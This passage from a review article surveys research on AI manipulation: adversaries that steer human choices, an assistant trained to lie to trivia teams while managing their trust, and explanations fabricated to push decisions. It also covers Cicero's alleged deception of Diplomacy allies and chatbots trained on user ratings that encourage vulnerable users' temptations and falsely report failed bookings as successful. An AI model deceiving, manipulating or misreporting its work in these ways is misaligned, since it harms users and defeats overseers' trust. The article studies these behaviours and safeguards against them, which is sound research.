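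The adversary's strategies also differed. Against Q-learners, it spread a few target rewards over the first half of the task and used up most of the other square's rewards near the end. Against the human-trained model, it opened with a steady run of target rewards. Records of 484 ordinary players contained enough information to reveal this difference, which a textbook theory of learning was too crude to show.

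Language models may be no better as stand-ins for people. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same framework to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the two-option task, people kept switching when they had gone without rewards for a while. The language models tended to settle on one option soon after it gave a reward, though GPT-3.5 did so somewhat less than the others. These are old systems, but an adversary trained against such rigid players would probably learn a poor model of how people choose.

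### From the laboratory to ordinary life

The participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments had little reason to resist being steered. They received 40 cents for taking part, plus one cent for each smiling face or unit earned. Being cheated out of an entire investment in the last round of the trust task cost them at most 20 cents. People may be more careful with their savings, but scrolling through an app for an hour arguably involves low-stakes choices too.

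The tasks were also unusually easy to control. Participants only had to pick a square, decide whether to press a key or choose how many of 20 units to send, and during play they learned only from what the adversary did. They couldn't leave for a better partner, ask a friend or read reviews of the trustee. A social media platform or game company controls many of the rewards its users receive, but a scammer who writes to strangers controls very little.

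The learner model was trained only on ordinary play, but the adversary pushes people into situations that rarely occur there, so the model may predict their choices poorly. The adversary can then end up exploiting errors in the model that no human shares. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this risk. Such errors may partly explain the gap between 76% for the simulated players and 70% for real ones, though the researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may also have differed.

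Retraining the adversary on data from its own interactions with people would shrink the gap, and a company with millions of users could do this continually. Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" when CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked, publicised the study (CSIRO, 2021).

We also don't know how much the adversary gained from tracking each person. It used the person's state in the squares and investment tasks but not in the self-control task, and the researchers never compared the two approaches in the same task. A fixed schedule of rewards that works on the typical player might produce most of the effect.

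Some evidence suggests that people differ in how easily they are steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial rewards in a two-option task and a self-control task, partly as a way to audit reward schedules. They used networks of only four numbers, which are small enough to examine in detail. Behaviour before the manipulation predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, enough to tell correctly 70% of the time whether someone is more susceptible than the median person. About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent at the start.

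This would be strong individual prediction by the standards of the earlier sections. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, some of the correlation is automatic, because an error that makes the starting point look too low also makes the change look too large. The result would be more convincing if the starting point were measured twice, with one measurement used for the prediction and the other to calculate the change.

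### An assistant that manages its teammates' trust

In the trust task, the adversary was a partner with its own interests, which might have put people on guard. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) instead disguised the adversary as a helper. Twenty-five teams of three university students each answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the three humans and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to members with the correct answer.

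For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and had a fixed accuracy of 75%. In each of the remaining 15, it chose whether to tell the truth or lie, aiming to lower the team's score. When it lied, if the teammate who had been most accurate so far was wrong in that round, it backed that teammate's answer.

A lie does no damage if nobody trusts the liar, so the assistant needed a model of how trust changes. One version used a formula from psychology. If the assistant has been right n_s times and wrong n_f times, the average trust in it is

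trust = (1 + w_s·n_s) / (2 + w_s·n_s + w_f·n_f)

where w_s and w_f say how strongly people react to successes and failures. Suppose failures count double, with w_s = 1 and w_f = 2. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust stands at 0.64. Another right answer raises it to 0.67, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.56. The assistant can compare the harm a lie would do now with the influence it would lose in later rounds.

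The other version replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on how earlier teams had divided their points. It used a summary of the last five rounds and planned five rounds ahead. On teams left out of the training data, it predicted the division of points better than the formula did, and better than assuming equal shares. The version of *Learning to Lie* presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, says that the psychological model is not much worse.

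The 13 teams with the data-driven attacker scored significantly worse in the last 15 rounds than before (p < 0.01). The drop was not significant for the 12 teams with the formula-based attacker (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), which suggests that a better model of people's trust makes an attack more harmful. But the attackers also had different goals and planned over different periods, so the trust model may not explain the whole difference.

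The study has no comparison team whose assistant lies equally often but at random. An assistant that gives more wrong answers will lower the score of anyone who listens to it, even if it has no model of their trust. So we can't tell how much of the damage required such a model.

The teams with the data-driven attacker noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer and fewer points to the answers the assistant backed, but much of the harm had already happened by then. Noticing was also easier for them because they learned the correct answer after each round. In most real work that feedback comes late or never, which would make a lying assistant harder to catch. It would also make the attack harder to plan, because the assistant's model relies on data about who has been right. Musaffar and colleagues think this makes their attack largely ineffective in practice.

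### Explanations chosen for their effect

An assistant can also steer people while giving everyone the same recommendations. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin changed only the explanations for the recommendations.

The participants used advice from an AI to judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a text is biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that gave every feature of the case a number for how much it counted for or against. For example, someone's education might count in favour of a high income and their short working week against it.

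Li and Yin first collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small network to predict them:

decision = H(x, y, e)

Here x is the case, y is the AI's recommendation and e is the explanation. The network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in e until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The numbers still had to add up to a total that supported the AI's recommendation, so the explanation looked consistent. The adjustment started from random values and never used the AI, so the explanations did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation.

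The first test used explanations designed to make people discriminate. In the income task, they were meant to make people say that men earn more than $50,000 and women don't. In the reoffending task, they were meant to make people predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. Li and Yin measured whether these explanations made wrong decisions fall more unevenly across groups than two standard kinds of explanation did.

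They counted wrong yeses and wrong noes separately. The manipulation significantly widened the gap between groups in three of the four tasks, each time for one of the two errors. The gap grew for wrong yeses in the income and reoffending tasks, and for wrong noes in the task about biased texts. The result for toxic texts was borderline.

In the second test, Li and Yin used the same method to help people make more accurate judgements. They chose the target decision by combining independent human judgements with the AI's recommendation, a combination that is usually more accurate than either alone. Participants who saw explanations designed to lead them to this decision were significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, people were already right more than 80% of the time.

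Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as useful and transparent as the others, whether the aim was harmful or helpful. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation and wasn't asked to look for tampering, so a warned user might be better at spotting it. The helpful version also counts as manipulation if the definition is based on concealment, because people received an invented account of the AI's reasons without knowing it.

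H describes how people in general react to a given case, recommendation and explanation, which is p(y | c) in the notation of the first section. It contains no information about the individual who decides. As in the self-control task, a population model built from data on fewer than a hundred people was enough to shift decisions. Information about the individual could increase the effect.

### Cicero and the cooperative use of human data

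A model of human play can also help a system work with people. Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, the game of negotiation and alliances from the previous section. Its developers described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. A system that learns such a game only by playing against copies of itself can develop habits that its copies understand and people don't. The developers therefore trained a network to imitate moves from human games, and made Cicero's planning stay close to it. In this kind of planning, the probability of choosing a move a is

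π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how likely a human would be to make the move, Q(a) is how good it is expected to be, and λ sets how much human habits count. Suppose people choose a cautious move 70% of the time and a bold one 30%, and the moves are worth 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the formula gives the bold move a probability of 54%. With a very large λ it returns to the human 30%, and with λ close to zero the bold move becomes almost certain.

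Cicero used this method both to predict the other players' moves and to choose its own. It then passed its plan to a language model, which wrote messages to match. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Because the games were anonymous, it could adapt to an opponent only through what that person did and wrote during the game.

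Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived people. Its developers said they had designed it to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, and to send messages that reflected the moves it was planning at the time. It could still withhold information or change its plan after making a promise. Peter Park and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2024) that Cicero went further. In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and told Germany once England believed the promise.

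If this account is right, Cicero was hiding its aim from England, and the exchange counts as manipulation by the definition used here. Diplomacy players accept the risk of betrayal, which excuses the behaviour within the game but doesn't make the message honest. The exchange also shows that training a system to write messages that fit its current plan is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the plan can include telling different things to different allies.

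Cicero's success is nevertheless poor evidence that it could persuade people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) analysed about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that Cicero usually won through better tactics and had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

### Targeting learned from users' ratings

In all these studies, researchers deliberately built a model of human behaviour or trust, but a chatbot could also learn to exploit its users without anyone planning it, if its developer trains it to get good ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely.

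The chatbot talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with more users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs or violence. In another, it booked tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

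When bad replies could win over every simulated user, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The therapist encouraged people to give in to their temptations. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sensible advice and only a small share, as low as 2%, reward encouragement. Background text suggested that this minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained chatbot gave harmful replies to the susceptible users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

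A chatbot can get higher ratings by treating the two groups differently. If the 98% like only sensible advice and the 2% like only encouragement, a chatbot that is sensible with everyone pleases 98% of users, one that encourages everyone pleases 2%, and one that gives each group what it likes pleases them all. The developer would see satisfaction rise by two percentage points and might well be content. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the change either, because they contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

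Targeting may not work when susceptible people are harder to identify, as they are in real life. Suppose the cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Among 1,000 users, the chatbot would pick out 18 of the 20 susceptible ones, along with 98 of the other 980. Encouraging all 116 would please 18 and annoy 98, so training on their ratings would discourage the behaviour. Training rewards targeting a rare group only if the cues are strong enough that most of the people the chatbot picks out belong to it. Williams and colleagues found that the exact cue hardly mattered, and that the result held even when the background text didn't call anyone gullible, but in their setup that text always distinguished the two groups. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have cues that reliable, but one talking to a stranger probably wouldn't.

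Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. This stopped the booking assistant from making false claims about bookings, but the assistant steered users away from booking more often instead. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on such ratings.

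All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers trained over up to ten steps, the process became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that ratings teach a chatbot to manipulate someone patiently over weeks. The profit-seeking trustee did manipulate patiently, but on a small scale, over ten rounds.

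Milder versions of the problem have occurred with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and programming questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Many users complained within days, partly because the flattery was so widespread. If it had reached only the 2% who liked it, there might have been hardly any complaints.

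## Whether knowing a person's traits makes AI persuasion stronger

An AI system can persuade people without knowing anything about them in advance. To measure how much knowing their traits helps, we have to compare a personalised message with the best message the same system could send to everyone. Many well-known results come from other comparisons, such as AI against a human, or a message that suits the reader against one that doesn't.

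### Adverts matched to personality

Political targeting by personality became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a company that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and folded in 2018. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how the company's chief executive promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities inferred from their online behaviour. His claims are poor evidence that the method worked, because he was promoting his own company's product.

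In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who had no connection with the company, published a scientific test of Facebook adverts designed to appeal to people with a particular level of extraversion or openness to experience. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, the adverts reached over 3.5 million people, and matching the adverts to people's predicted personality changed what they bought.

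Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the design makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the advert. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platform's algorithm shows each advert to a mix of users optimised for that advert, so two adverts can reach different kinds of people even in what looks like a randomised test.

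Suppose that 10% of keen shoppers and 2% of other people buy a product, whether they see the matched or the mismatched advert. If the platform happens to show the matched advert to an audience that is half keen shoppers, 6% will buy. If only a quarter of those who see the mismatched advert are keen shoppers, 4% will buy. The matched advert then appears to work 50% better, although its content made no difference.

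In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can distort field studies but argued that this was very unlikely to explain these results. The algorithm would have had to find better customers for the matched advert each time, whichever personality the advert was meant for. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how plausible the alternative is, and random assignment would have made it unnecessary. In *Psychological targeting*, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) also disputed the conclusion that the technique is effective enough to need regulation.

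Researchers can test adverts without relying on a platform by showing them to people in a survey. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments with political adverts that a language model had classified as suited to people high or low in openness. Adverts that matched participants' personality kept an advantage over mismatched ones even when the researchers warned participants about the targeting. But the researchers knew participants' openness from a questionnaire, while a campaign would usually have to infer it.

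### What a weak profile is worth

Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience made up of two equal groups. A message moves people 4 points if it matches their group and 2 points if it doesn't. If the campaign assigns the messages at random, it moves people 3.0 points on average. If it uses a classifier that puts a share a of people in the right group, the average is

4a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 2a

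At 60% accuracy, which is roughly what classifiers can achieve when predicting personality from social media data, this comes to 3.2 points. A perfect classifier would achieve 4.0. A 60% accurate classifier therefore captures a fifth of the possible gain over random assignment, an improvement of less than 7%.

A small gain can still matter in a large population. If each point means one more person in a hundred votes for the campaign's candidate, the weak classifier would add 2,000 votes per million people. But the campaign could also try to write a better message for everybody. A single message that moved both groups 3.5 points would work better than targeting with any classifier that is less than 75% accurate.

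The example also shows why comparing matched with mismatched messages exaggerates the value of targeting. Matched messages do 2 points better than mismatched ones, but even perfect targeting does only 1 point better than assigning messages at random, and half a point better than sending everyone the better general message.

Targeting helps more when the wrong message backfires. If the mismatched message moved people 2 points in the wrong direction, random assignment would produce an average shift of only 1.0 point, and the 60% classifier would raise that to 1.6. So a profile's value depends on how differently people respond to the same message as well as on its accuracy.

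### GPT-4 with its opponent's details

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation in live debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on a topic such as school uniforms, arguing a side the researchers assigned at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

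The table compares the odds of agreeing more with the opponent's side to those in debates between two people without personal details. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal details | −16% | −42% to +23% |

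The first row is the source of the often-quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive (1.81/2.81 = 0.64). That row compares GPT-4 with personal details to humans without them, so the figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of having the details.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the details. The ratio of their odds is 1.81/1.22, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the details than without them. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). The *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, changes the value to P = 0.07, with an interval from −3% to +128%, so the details may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds. The researchers now say that this comparison can't establish that personalisation gives GPT-4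 an additional advantage.

The debate format also affects how we should read the results, because arguing for a side tends to make people believe in it. In three of the four conditions, participants moved towards the side they had been defending. The exception was GPT-4 with personal details. People reading an advert or getting advice from a chatbot aren't usually writing arguments against it.

### Personal details compared with other improvements

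*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

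The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the user's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on past conversations that included these answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave the same personal information to a reward model, which scores possible replies.

The reward model was GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The reward model has much the same role as the learner model in the previous section. It also works without personal information, and then it predicts how people in general respond.

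| Change | Additional persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the system personal information | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial language models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open language models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personal information had a statistically reliable effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but the effect never exceeded one point with any method. The average condition in the study moved people 9.4 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth to that. Telling the model in one sentence to use facts and evidence added five times as much as personalisation.

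Behavioural data still helped. Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The gain came from learning which replies persuade people in general.

The 0.43 points also measure only what personal information adds to a conversation in which users explain their views anyway. Someone who says they oppose a new railway because of its cost tells the chatbot more about which argument to use than their age and gender would. A system that sends a single message can't learn this way, so having a profile in advance might help it more.

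### AI against expert persuaders

An overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

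The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The researchers measured effects against a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
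| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. No individual did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and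 participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The correlation with claims doesn't prove that they cause the AI's whole advantage, because limiting its messages also changed other things, such as how human it seemed. But the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined, using the same fact-heavy approach, so it apparently didn't need a different style for each.

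The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. These are small sums from people paid to take part in research, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI could triple what people give out of their own savings.

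### Why the results on personalisation differ

The two trials that gave AI systems personal details are more consistent than their headline results suggest. If people's ratings vary by 15 to 25 points around the values predicted from their earlier answers, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to an increase in odds of roughly 3% to 5%. That is within the corrected interval from the GPT-4 debates, which runs from −3% to +128%. The debate trial had 150 conversations in each of its four main conditions, too few to distinguish a tiny effect from a large one.

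There may also be a real difference, because the chatbots could write different amounts. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Suppose there are ten arguments on an issue and only one would convince a given person. A chatbot that has room for two and picks them at random will include the right one 20% of the time, and a profile that doubles its chances raises this to 40%. A chatbot with room for all ten will include the right one even without a profile. One possible reason Hackenburg and colleagues give for why making more claims works is that people are then more likely to come across an argument that appeals to them.

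If this explanation is right, personalisation should help most in short formats such as adverts, text messages and social media replies, and least in long conversations. An experiment could test this by giving the same AI the same profile and varying only how much it may write.

The trials also used fairly weak profiles, since age, gender and party are poor predictors of how someone will respond to an argument about school uniforms. In the price-list study described earlier, a few of a person's earlier choices were more useful than their demographic profile. A system that knew which arguments had changed someone's mind before might gain more than 0.43 points. However, the British experiments included people's own reasons for their views, which should be more useful than demographics, and the gain was still small.

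Participants in both trials supplied their details themselves. An operator who had to infer them would make mistakes, which would normally reduce the gain further. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. They tailored some comments to attributes that a language model had inferred from the users' earlier posts. They hadn't told the users about the experiment, and after strong criticism they said they wouldn't publish the results. The experiment shows how easily someone can automate inference and persuasion together, but it is not good evidence that the inferred attributes made the comments more convincing.

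### Choosing whom to persuade

A persuader can use personal information to decide whom to approach as well as what to say. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the statement moved by 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants. This 5.8-point difference is over 13 times the gain from personalising the conversation.

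Part of the difference arises because people who already agree have less room to change their views. But a campaign that pays for each conversation would still get more change for its money by talking to opponents. It could find them by asking people where they stand on the issue, without knowing anything about their personalities.

Choosing victims may be even more useful to somebody who wants to cause harm. A fraudster can send the same message to everyone on a list of people who have fallen for a similar scam. The trials of personalised conversation don't measure this advantage because the researchers assigned participants to the AI at random, so the small effects in those trials don't show that personal data are of little use to a manipulator.

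### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In the political trials, participants knew which issue they were discussing and could examine the arguments, although some of the factual claims were false. The manipulative agents that Sabour and colleagues tested, described in the first section, hid their aim. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them.

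The article gives two versions of the financial results. In its summary, 35.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had only a hidden objective. In its results section, the figures are 28.3% and 61.4%. Both versions give 59.6% for the agent that also had a list of psychological tactics. The hidden objective had a large effect in either version. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral agent and about 5% with either manipulative agent.

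The tactics mostly made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had the tactics, compared with 13% when it didn't. The agent adapted its tactics, but the reported differences are between topics. It used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of those about emotional problems, where it relied more on pleasant feelings. An agent can adapt to a situation like this without a profile of the person.

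The experiment gives some hints about who is susceptible. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (P = 0.03), and there were weaker signs that unemployed people (P = 0.08) and those with more trust in AI (P = 0.09) did too. In the emotional scenarios, people who cared more about reciprocity and social norms did better (P = 0.008). The researchers examined several characteristics among 233 people, and different ones mattered in the two domains, so the experiment would need to be repeated before treating any of them as a reliable sign of vulnerability.

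### Predicting whose beliefs will change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 conversations (the PUPPET dataset) in which people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a hidden aim that was good for the user, or no hidden aim. In three of the six conditions, the chatbot also had the user's profile.

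For example, a participant might ask whether to start investing, while the chatbot had the hidden aim of getting people to spend more. Before and after the conversation, the participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

The researchers first asked whether existing tests for manipulative language identify the conversations that change people's beliefs most. They used GPT-4o to apply four of these tests, which produced nine scores. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

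This fits the finding that adding tactics didn't increase harmful choices. A chatbot can use flattery that has no effect, or change someone's mind with a calm but one-sided list of facts. The scores may also have measured manipulation poorly, since they came from one fairly old language model. So we can't assume that conversations with more manipulative language changed users' beliefs more.

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict a user's final rating from the conversation and the user's initial rating. In a second version, the models also received the user's demographics and Big Five personality scores. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief.

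| Model | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Only DeepSeek gained noticeably from the profile. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with actual belief change, which is enough to tell correctly 65% of the time whether someone's belief will change more than the median person's. That accuracy came from reading the conversation, not from knowing the person's character.

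The predictions were still far from precise. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22. The models' errors, measured the same way, ranged from 20.0 to 21.9. Not all the models underestimated how much people's beliefs changed on average, although, according to the article's summary, models do so systematically. The average change was 3.3 points, and GPT-4o predicted about 2, while Gemini and Llama predicted roughly 5 to 6.

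These models read the whole conversation before predicting anything. A manipulator would need to predict the effect of a reply before sending it, which is harder. But it could try many replies on many people and learn from the results, as the researchers who built the reward model did.

### Months of conversation

Every experiment in this section measured the effect of a short encounter, usually 10 to 15 minutes long. Most of that effect fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a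 new decision about giving.

A companion app, which offers friendship or romance, can talk to the same person every day. Suppose one conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any change remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total change right after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, eventually levelling off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. Frequent contact would then do more to keep a belief in place than to push it further. This assumes later conversations work as well as the first. They might work less well because the person has heard the arguments before, or better because the person has come to trust the app.

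Long contact would also give the app a record of how the user reacted to hundreds of earlier messages. This is better personal data than an age or a personality score, and closer to what the profit-seeking trustee used to build investors' trust. The trials of personalised persuasion barely tested this kind of knowledge. An experiment could test it by having one version of a chatbot keep its record of each user and another erase its record after every conversation, then comparing what the two groups of users believe and do after several months.

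## Safeguards against trait inference and manipulation

The developer of a companion app could make it safer by storing fewer of each user's messages, stopping the model from inferring sensitive traits, or rewarding the model for something other than keeping users engaged. Researchers can test the finished app on people, and governments can ban some uses of it. So far, researchers have tested most of the technical safeguards only on short texts or simulated users.

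### Collecting less data

Companies often remove names and email addresses from behavioural data before they share it, but this offers little protection if the behaviour itself is distinctive. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, identified chess players from their moves alone. They trained a network on 63.7 million online games to turn each game into 512 numbers, so that games by the same player get similar numbers. To identify an unknown player, they averaged the numbers from 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among 2,844 candidates.

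The network found the right player 98% of the time. Many players repeat memorised openings, so the researchers also tested it without the moves before move 15. It still found the right player 86% of the time. It did equally well on players whose games were not in its training data. With 41,184 candidates, its accuracy was 54%.

Such matching works because combinations of habits quickly become rare. If one person in 50 uses each of four apps, and people choose apps independently, only one in 6.25 million uses all four. Real choices aren't independent, but *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) reports that four apps were enough to single out 91.2% of people in data on 3.5 million smartphone users. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) reports a similar result for the websites people visit. Anyone with a second, named record of the same habits can then connect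 the two.

Steering a person may not require knowing their name. The trustee that built up investors' trust and then kept their money had access only to the investors' choices in earlier rounds.

Collecting less data makes people harder to identify. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), models picked the right player out of 400 in 98.3% of cases when given every move from 100 games. With ten games and each side's first 15 moves removed, accuracy fell to 11%, which is still 44 times as accurate as guessing. Few companies would voluntarily discard that much data.

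Platforms can also make it harder for outsiders to gather data. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast anyone can download users' posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. Redacting a text before publishing it may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Lermen's team gave an AI agent with web search partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had released, and the agent apparently identified nine of the scientists. The researchers had to check the matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain.

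People also cannot protect themselves from a model of how people behave in general by withholding their own data. The adversary in the self-control task needed no information about the person it was playing against.

### Rewriting text until the attacker fails

People can also change what they write before they post it. Standard tools mask names, places and dates, but they miss clues that depend on background knowledge. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

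One method of anonymizing text uses one language model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used. The editor removes those clues or makes them vaguer, and the attacker tries again. This continues until the attacker can't infer any more attributes or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

In a test of the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, GPT-4, acting as the attacker, correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. Some of the remaining correct answers are guesses based on what is typical. If someone writes about lipstick, the attacker will guess that the writer is a woman even after rewriting has removed every mention of her sex. Rewriting works best on precise details.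 After three rounds, the attacker identified the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%.

Fifty people then rated a sample of synthetic comments. Most raters found the rewritten version usable for 93% of the comments, compared with 37% for the masked version. But the text lost some meaning with each round, and its score for preserving meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

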